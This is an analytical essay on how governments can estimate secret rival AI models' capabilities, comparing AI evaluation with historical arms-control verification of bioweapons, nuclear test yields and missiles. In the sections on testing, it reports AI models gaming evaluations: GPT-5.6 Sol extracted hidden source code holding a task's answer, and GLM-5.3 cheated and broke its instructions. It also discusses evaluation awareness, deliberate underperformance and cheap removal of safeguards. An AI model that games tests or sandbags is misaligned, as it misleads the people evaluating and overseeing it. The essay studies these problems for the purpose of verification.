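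Nobody outside China seems to have a good public estimate of the Chinese lead. It may be small, because Chinese developers have less computing power to spare and many have won users by releasing their weights quickly. But Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, and the government could order a company to keep a model secret. American agencies get some information before a release, as they did about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, but it may not cover what the model can do.

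### Documents, intercepted messages and insiders

A source inside the company can supply much of the missing information. Internal test results would include the model's failures and its results without safeguards. An analyst could learn from the training recipe how many tokens the developer used and how much it relied on post-training or distillation. These details would help the analyst estimate the computation used and judge whether the developer could soon repeat its success. An insider may also know the schedule and whether the model is intended for paying customers or a military unit. Tests of the model can't identify the intended user, since the same weights can serve both.

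Staff write internal documents for their colleagues, so these documents are less promotional than press releases. A team may still exaggerate its results to get more chips, and a rival can plant a false document. Intercepted messages tend to be fragments full of code names, and an analyst may not know which model a message refers to. Human sources can answer follow-up questions, but they have their own motives and often know only their part of a project.

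A genuine message from a well-placed person can also be wrong. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The model had found the solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Mathematicians corrected Weil almost at once because he had posted the claim in public. An intelligence agency that had intercepted the same words in a private message would not have had mathematicians to correct them.

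More recently, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that over two dozen people had told Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described systems that surpass every released model in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control, and some thought the public might never get them. With that many sources, one liar can't have invented the story, although colleagues may be repeating the same office talk. One supporting example can be checked. A mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had verified the proof.

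### Pasechnik, Alibek and Curveball

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem with the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons work. Much of this took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. Analysts suspected a weapons programme for years, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in 1979 near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American satellites photographed large plants, but tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so analysts could not tell from the pictures what the plants were making.

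Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He explained that Biopreparat's main purpose was to develop weapons, including plague that resisted antibiotics, and described what its institutes did. His account gave Britain and the United States enough confidence to confront the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment for testing germs as aerosols that was hard to explain as civilian research.

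Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, was Biopreparat's deputy head before he came to the United States in 1992. He knew more about the scale of production than Pasechnik did. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, and said that in wartime it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year. American visitors saw the plant's enormous fermentation tanks in 1995. Some of his other claims, such as one about combining smallpox with Ebola, remain disputed. He was probably a better witness on the factories he had managed than on research he had only heard about.

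Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, told a similar story. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories on trucks. US military intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on his interviews, although only one American official met him before the war. US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted making the story up.

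Satellite images had already contradicted his account by showing a wall across the route he said the trucks took through a particular building. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. A second source seemed to support the story, and his report stayed in use even though US military intelligence had labelled him a fabricator in 2002. Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, who led the official US inquiry, described both failures in their 2005 report.

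### Checking an insider's claim about a model

Pasechnik and Curveball both gave plenty of detail and named places that others could examine. Pasechnik's account held up after later visits and the arrival of a second insider, while analysts explained away the evidence against Curveball. An analyst should therefore decide in advance which findings would count against a source.

A claim that a secret model is "superhuman at hacking" is too vague to check. The source should say which version of the model was tested, on which test, with what tools and how much computation, and how often it failed. Details about the site, the chips or the planned release date are also useful because satellites or later events can confirm them. But they mostly show that the source has access to the project, and a source who is right about them can still be wrong about what the model can do.

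The best evidence an insider can bring out is work that an analyst can check without trusting anyone, such as a Lean proof or a program that exploits an unknown flaw in software the analyst can run. The source may still have picked the one success in a thousand attempts, so it is better if the analyst chooses the tasks. An insider who can use the model could give it 20 unpublished problems from the agency and bring back every answer. If 15 were right, the estimated success rate on problems of that kind would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. Quick answers would also make it less likely that human experts had written them. However, the developer could log the questions and catch the source.

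A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a certain capability, and that an insider is four times as likely to report it if it is real. One report raises the probability to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. If the second person merely heard the story from the first, it should stay at 50%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

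Insider reports about models also go out of date faster than reports about weapons factories. Stepnogorsk still had its tanks three years after Alibek arrived in the United States. A developer can retrain a model or give it better tools within weeks, and a source who has already left the company won't know what the changed model can do.

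## Why having the weights still leaves capabilities uncertain

A well-placed insider might be able to smuggle out the model's weights. The state that receives them can then have its own staff run and test the model, instead of depending on a customer account, the developer's reports or an informant's memory. The tests will still leave a range of possible abilities, and the upper end of that range is the hardest to establish.

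Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, which creates a good opportunity to study this problem. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan have tested these models, and sometimes two institutes have tested the same model within weeks of each other.

### What a state gets with the weights

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, reports tests of a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. Tests like these don't need a large cluster. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes at eight bits each and fit in the memory of one server with eight H200s.

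Testers who run a model themselves avoid the problems of testing through a customer account. They can keep their questions secret, repeat a task thousands of times and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

Published weights come with instructions, however. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommended, then reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Stolen weights might come without recommended settings or published scores, and their new owners could run the model badly without realising it. Open models are therefore easier to assess than stolen ones would be.

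The file also leaves out much of what the rival uses with the model. The rival has its own *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task. It may have private data, such as a map of a target's computer network or unpublished laboratory results. It may also have far more chips. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes proof, 1,300 times the limit that Britain's AISI sets for one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack. A state with the same weights but only a few servers could not repeat an effort of that size.

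The weights also don't show how their owner uses them. The House committees describe breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker combined a DeepSeek model with a Chinese open-source tool for probing networks. Someone who had tested only the model would not have known about that combination. The attacker's skill and the banks' defences also affected the outcome, so the breaches are an imperfect measure of what the model can do.

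### What a success and a failure prove

A tester who sees a model write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) knows that it can, even if it fails on later attempts. If the model never writes one, the tester learns only that this set-up and this number of attempts didn't produce one, and another team with better tools or more patience might still get one from the same model.

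*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates the asymmetry. UK AISI and CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt.

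That single success shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once it has initial access. The institutes could easily have missed it. If the model's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts will all fail 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and five attempts will all fail 59% of the time. One success in ten is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence.

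In the same assessment, Kimi K3 failed on all 41 tasks to achieve the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models succeeded on an average of 20. This large difference is good evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker. But a model with a 2% chance on each task would fail all 41 about 44% of the time, and an owner who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 20 successes. These calculations also assume that the owner uses the same set-up as the testers, and no number of failures in that set-up can rule out success in one that nobody has tried.

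But a success has to be genuine. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but also violate its instructions in separate tests. A success also proves only that the model can succeed under the test's conditions. The test "The Last Ones", for example, has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

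### Drawing out more of a model's ability

Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. It ranges from rewording a question, which takes minutes, to months of further training.

Prompting usually brings the smallest gains in recent models. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Some of that gain may come from making the final answer easier to grade.

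A better harness can matter far more. The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens and no change to the weights.

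The newer GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on non-public games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
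|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard column also shows the gain from more computation per answer. Astra's score more than tripled between low and maximum effort, although it did better with no reasoning than with a little. The last two increases in effort added only 4.5 and 3.4 points, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical. In the other harness, the model scored 96.7% with no reasoning, so the plateau was a limit of the model in the Standard harness. A tester with only that harness might reasonably have put the model's ceiling somewhere in the 60s.

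ARC Prize reasonably used a plain harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Someone who wants to know how dangerous a model is should instead use the best harness its owner could plausibly build. Outsiders also build harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source one, says Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the score would mean much less if it came from the public games.

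A harness can include tools, and a model may also make its own. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards to find routes, plan fights and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A rival's cyber unit would presumably have better tools than those a model writes during a test.

Extra time seems to help less with hacking than extra reasoning did in the puzzle games. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (GLM-5-Team, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym with a two-hour limit per task and 130 with a six-hour limit, an increase of 24%.

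Further training produced the most worrying gain, which was in cyber capability. According to the model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". The score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and from 4.6% to 28.3% on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work. Z.ai says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training.

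These are the developer's own figures, but others broadly support them. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits. The comparison with Mythos Preview that the House committees cited seems to come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's ExploitBench score for Mythos Preview, 57.2%, is close to Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3.

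Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had a version of the base model that Z.ai turned into GLM-5.3 within about three months. No one could have learned from testing GLM-5.2 as released how much more capable Z.ai would make it.

### Several testers, one model

The institutes that test Chinese models usually express the result in months behind American ones. CAISI has used a method from school testing to compare models that took different tests. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

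pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI's evaluation gave DeepSeek's V4-Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time. The closest American match to V4-Pro was GPT-5, which is consistent with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap.

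On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro instead looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. A faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the difference, because CAISI had reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. The choice of tests mattered more. CAISI committed to its list in advance and included private tests, which a developer is less likely to have trained on. In one of them, PortBench, the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although the two models performed about equally on the tests DeepSeek reported.

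In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined only the cyber capabilities of V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. It used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, as well as longer simulated attacks such as "The Last Ones".

| Model | Tester and tests | Performs like | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek, tests it reported | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
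| V4-Pro | CAISI, nine tests in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| V4-Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

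AISI's overall estimate is that the two models trail by 4 to 7 months. That slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is. It did worse in the long attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models at hacking even then. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. A better harness might well solve the planning problem.

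AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, so a state worried about biological weapons would learn nothing from them. CAISI's overall score isn't much better for this purpose, since it averages results across fields, and a model may be strong in some and weak in others. V4-Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but scored 34 points lower on PortBench.

Testers disagree on whether China is catching up. AISI found that open models' delay in cyber, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. CAISI's chart covers more fields and shows a widening gap between the US and China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the gap has stayed fairly constant on the independent Artificial Analysis index, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. But the three measures use different tests, so their results could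 differ even if nobody had an agenda.

### When the developer helps

A state with stolen weights could attribute some of this uncertainty to poor access, but METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that much of it would remain even with the developer's full help. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also shared the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to its own harness and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

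METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is the time that a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
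|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

None of the three ways to score cheating is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model that might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for some of the longest and most informative tasks. For someone worried about hacking, the cheating is also evidence of that ability, since breaking into a hidden part of the test takes some of the same skills.

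METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI shared. A state that stole the weights would know the trend but might not have those scores.

Models may also behave differently when tested, and a developer could train one to underperform. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't say how often. METR is concerned that future models could learn to hide bad behaviour, and thinks that checking for this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which the weights alone don't provide.

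### What an upper bound would take

A state with the weights can reduce this uncertainty by testing the model more thoroughly. CAISI and AISI both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported a similar result, placing the model in the range of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testers who run several models in the same way can rank them fairly reliably, even if they don't know how much more each could do with better elicitation.

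Partial results also make failures more informative. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's suites of long attacks, but it often scouted the target or completed an early stage of the break-in. A model that gets that far is closer to success than one that can't start, and a tester can guess which missing skill or tool would help most.

The published tests didn't try to find the most the models could do. AISI did no special elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the models slightly. CAISI left the models' refusal training in place, though this hardly mattered for exploits, because GLM-5.2 never refused in a sample of ten exploit tasks. A state that took the threat seriously could spend much more, giving several independent teams the best available harnesses and large token budgets. It could then train copies of the model on the dangerous skill, as a rival might,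 and see how far they improve. This worst-case training needs chips, good practice tasks and experienced staff, but it addresses the largest gap in ordinary testing.

GLM-5.3's scores give an idea of how much improvement a tester would have needed to allow for without such training. If a cautious analyst in July 2026 had doubled GLM-5.2's 24.4% on ExploitBench to allow for everything Z.ai might still do, that ceiling of 48.8% would have been too low within about three months. On Terminal Bench 3.0 the score rose sixfold, so even a ceiling of five times GLM-5.2's score would have been too low.

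An upper bound is a claim that nobody will be able to do a certain thing with the model within a certain time. To defend it, testers would have to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the rival could, including further training, and still find the model well short of the dangerous capability. They would need good reason to think the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. They would also have to assume that the rival doesn't have a much better method, harness or private data, and allow a margin in case it does. The bound would also need an expiry date, because tools and training methods improve.

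METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. That conclusion also relied on there being "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances are roughly what a model's access and tools allow it to do. A developer can tell METR about such changes. Someone with a copy of the weights could learn the architecture from it, but would have to guess the training incentives and what the rival lets the model do.

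A bound is easiest to defend for a model that is far from dangerous. If a small model can't complete the early steps of any attack, even after determined further training, a modest improvement in its harness is unlikely to make it a threat. States would care most about models close to the danger threshold, but for these models the allowance for untried methods may be larger than the remaining distance to the threshold. In that case, testers can't say that the model is safe.

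## How earlier arms control dealt with what it could not measure

Earlier arms control treaties also had to limit military abilities that neither side could measure directly. Negotiators usually limited something observable instead, such as the weight of a warship or the size of an underground explosion, and then argued about how much ability it represented. The argument over nuclear tests is the best documented, and it involved two separate problems, detecting an explosion and estimating its size.

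### Three inspections or seven

Underground nuclear tests and earthquakes both produce seismic waves, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell them apart. The United States therefore wanted any ban on all nuclear tests to include inspections of suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its proposal the next year, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies.

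By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was again offering two or three inspections a year. The United States had come down to 10 and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. It argued that without inspections the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons. (A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13.)

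*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even President Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

Seismology couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose 100 seismic events a year remained unexplained, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would catch at least one test 14% of the time, and seven would do so 31% of the time. Inspectors would have done better in practice by choosing the most suspicious events, but no seismologist could say what chance of detection was enough to deter the Soviet Union.

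According to a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the American and British ambassadors offered Khrushchev a compromise in April of about 30 inspections spread over seven years. On 15 July he withdrew his own offer and refused any inspections. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, who saw no use in arguing and said that the West would accept a narrower ban without inspections. The treaty signed three weeks later banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, where they had failed to agree on verification.

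### From a seismic wave to a yield

Negotiators returned to underground tests in 1974, this time to limit their *yield*, the energy they release. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), they finished the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks and had it printed with a blank space for the limit. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then agreed in Moscow on a limit of 150 kilotons.

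To check the limit from abroad, analysts had to convert seismic waves into kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how. A seismograph records P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Analysts measure the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds and divide it by the duration of one cycle. The logarithm of the result, corrected for distance, is the magnitude m. They average it over many stations and find the yield Y in kilotons from:

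m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

The constants a and b come from explosions whose yield is already known. The US government kept its own values secret, but Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, published a formula for the main Soviet site for large tests, in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀ Y

A test of exactly 150 kilotons there should have a magnitude of about 6.2.

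A small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. If the magnitude is wrong by Δm, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10^(Δm/b). With Sykes's value for b, a magnitude error of 0.1 changes the estimate by a factor of 1.34, and an error of 0.35 by a factor of 2.8.

### Why Soviet tests looked too large

American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, so they based their formula for estimating yield from seismic magnitude on those. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the Nevada version for large explosions as log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95, where Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the magnitude. By this formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.7, half a unit less than a test of the same yield in Kazakhstan.

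Most of the difference comes from the rock deep below the two sites. Nevada is geologically young and active, and the rock there is unusually hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The Soviet site is on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves well. An analyst therefore has to subtract a correction from a Soviet test's magnitude before applying the Nevada formula. The table shows this for a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, which is 150 kilotons by Sykes's formula.

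| Correction subtracted | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 630 |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 173 |
| 0.50 | 5.70 | 150 |

According to Evernden and Marsh, the US government refused to accept that the difference existed until 1977. It then adopted a correction of 0.2, although they say the evidence already supported at least 0.4. Evernden had helped to discover the effect in the early 1970s, so he was not a neutral judge of the delay. But the Office of Technology Assessment also reports that scientific panels repeatedly told the government to use a larger correction, and that the government raised the figure several times.

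Experts still disagreed about the right value. The Office of Technology Assessment put it at 0.3 to 0.4, while Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45 for Kazakhstan. According to Sykes, these estimates differ partly because the lower range compares explosions in the same type of rock. Most American tests took place in softer rock, which raises the overall difference to between 0.4 and 0.5.

Analysts could check the correction using Rayleigh waves, which don't need it because they travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock below Nevada. Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P-wave estimates for 33 Soviet tests were three to four times as high as Rayleigh-wave estimates.

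### The charges of cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. One argument was that the largest Soviet tests had much higher seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but the difference in rock between the two countries' test sites would produce that gap even if the yields were equal. The other was that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had grown after the first two years of the limit, from a magnitude of about 5.8 to 6.2, so if the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have been over it. But the Soviet Union may have been testing well below the limit at first, or may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

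Seismic estimates of yield also had random errors. In 1986 the State Department described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons meant, with 95% confidence, a true yield between 75 and 300 kilotons. Most seismologists thought they could reduce the factor to about 1.5 by combining several types of seismic wave. Even with a perfect correction for the rock, about half of all tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would appear to exceed it.

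The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole pattern of tests and concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, and the same method put about as many American tests over it. Sykes later reached the same conclusion with better data. His five highest estimates for tests between 1976 and mid-1988 ranged from 157 to 170 kilotons, all within 13% of the limit, though he acknowledged that he could not rule out violations of 10% or less.

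A government could hardly plan to cheat by exploiting random errors, because it couldn't know in advance which of its tests would look too large. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that a systematic error, which always pushes estimates in the same direction, can be more dangerous. A state could exploit such an error if it was large and the other side didn't know about it. More seismographs wouldn't correct for the difference in rock, because it affects P waves from the site wherever they are recorded.

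The obvious remedy was to measure some Soviet explosions of known yield. The treaty's protocol required both sides to exchange geological data and the results of calibration shots, but only after ratification. The US Senate was reluctant to ratify, partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Many experts also saw little value in Soviet data that nobody could check independently.

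### The Joint Verification Experiment

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how the two governments renegotiated how the treaty would be verified from 1982 to 1990. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They arranged for each country to explode a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site in 1988 while a team from the other country measured the explosion on site.

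The Americans estimated the size of underground nuclear explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Workers lower an electrical cable into a hole next to the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the intact part shortens, and a larger explosion shortens it faster. The method does not depend on how well distant rock transmits seismic waves, but it needs careful surveying, because at around 150 kilotons an error of one metre in the cable's distance from the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

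The official results for the Soviet explosion of 14 September 1988 remained classified, but the New York Times reported that the American team had measured 115 kilotons and the Soviet team 122. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, using formulas they had worked out before the experiment. The close match strongly supported the larger correction, although it came from a single explosion.

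In 1989 Soviet researchers published the yields of several older tests. Sykes had left these tests out when he first fitted his formula, but they still fell close to the line, which strengthened the case for it. He also found that P waves varied in strength across the Soviet site by up to 0.145 magnitude units, enough to change a yield estimate by a factor of 1.5. He therefore used separate corrections for three areas, since even a well-calibrated formula applied only to a particular area.

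The treaty came into force in December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with making ratification possible. The Reagan administration had wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above 50 kilotons, which would have required foreign staff at the site each time. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a few calibration shots would be enough, because seismic estimates would then be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, the same as CORRTEX.

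Even from an accurate yield, a rival could learn little about the weapons a country could build. Sykes quotes an American analyst who explained that the United States was testing some large strategic weapons at reduced yield to stay under the limit. The treaty restricted the size of explosions, but both countries kept developing new warheads.

### Counting every missile as if it carried several warheads

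The SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited American and Soviet long-range weapons, faced a similar problem with missiles. Satellites could count the silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. A missile with several independently targeted warheads was much more dangerous than a missile with one, and the treaty set a separate ceiling of 1,200 launchers for such multiple-warhead missiles.

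The negotiators solved the problem with a *counting rule*. Once either country had flight-tested a type of missile with several independently targeted warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the ceiling, whatever was on the missile inside. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, some silos held single-warhead missiles but looked much like silos for missiles with several warheads. The Soviet Union eventually agreed to count them all. The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, with a maximum of ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18.

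Counting each missile by what its type had carried in flight tests deliberately overstated what some missiles carried, but it gave a number that both sides could check. It worked because neither military would rely on a multiple-warhead missile that it had never flown, and the other side could watch test flights with radar and intercept the missile's radio signals. The New START treaty of 2010 instead counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, which required inspectors at the bases.

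### The range of the Backfire bomber

No such rule was available for the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire. SALT II limited heavy bombers that could reach the other country, and the two sides disagreed about whether the Backfire could. The Soviet Union said it was a medium-range aircraft for use in Europe, in Asia and at sea. American intelligence agencies could photograph and count the bombers, but the CIA's estimate of their range was well below the Air Force's.

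A bomber's range depends on its speed, altitude and load, on whether it refuels in the air, and on whether the crew has to return. Almost any estimate of its range was therefore defensible under some set of assumptions. Testers face a similar difficulty when an AI model's score depends on its tools and how much computation it is allowed to use.

The negotiators left the Backfire out of the treaty's totals. Brezhnev instead gave President Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental range, including by refuelling it in the air, and would not increase the production rate, which he confirmed was 30 a year. American critics complained that a promise about range was hard to verify, but American agencies could at least monitor the number of bombers.

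### Tons and inches

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited fleets by weight and gun size. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan could have 315,000. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches. The treaty defined weight as a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers, so that countries would at least measure the same thing.

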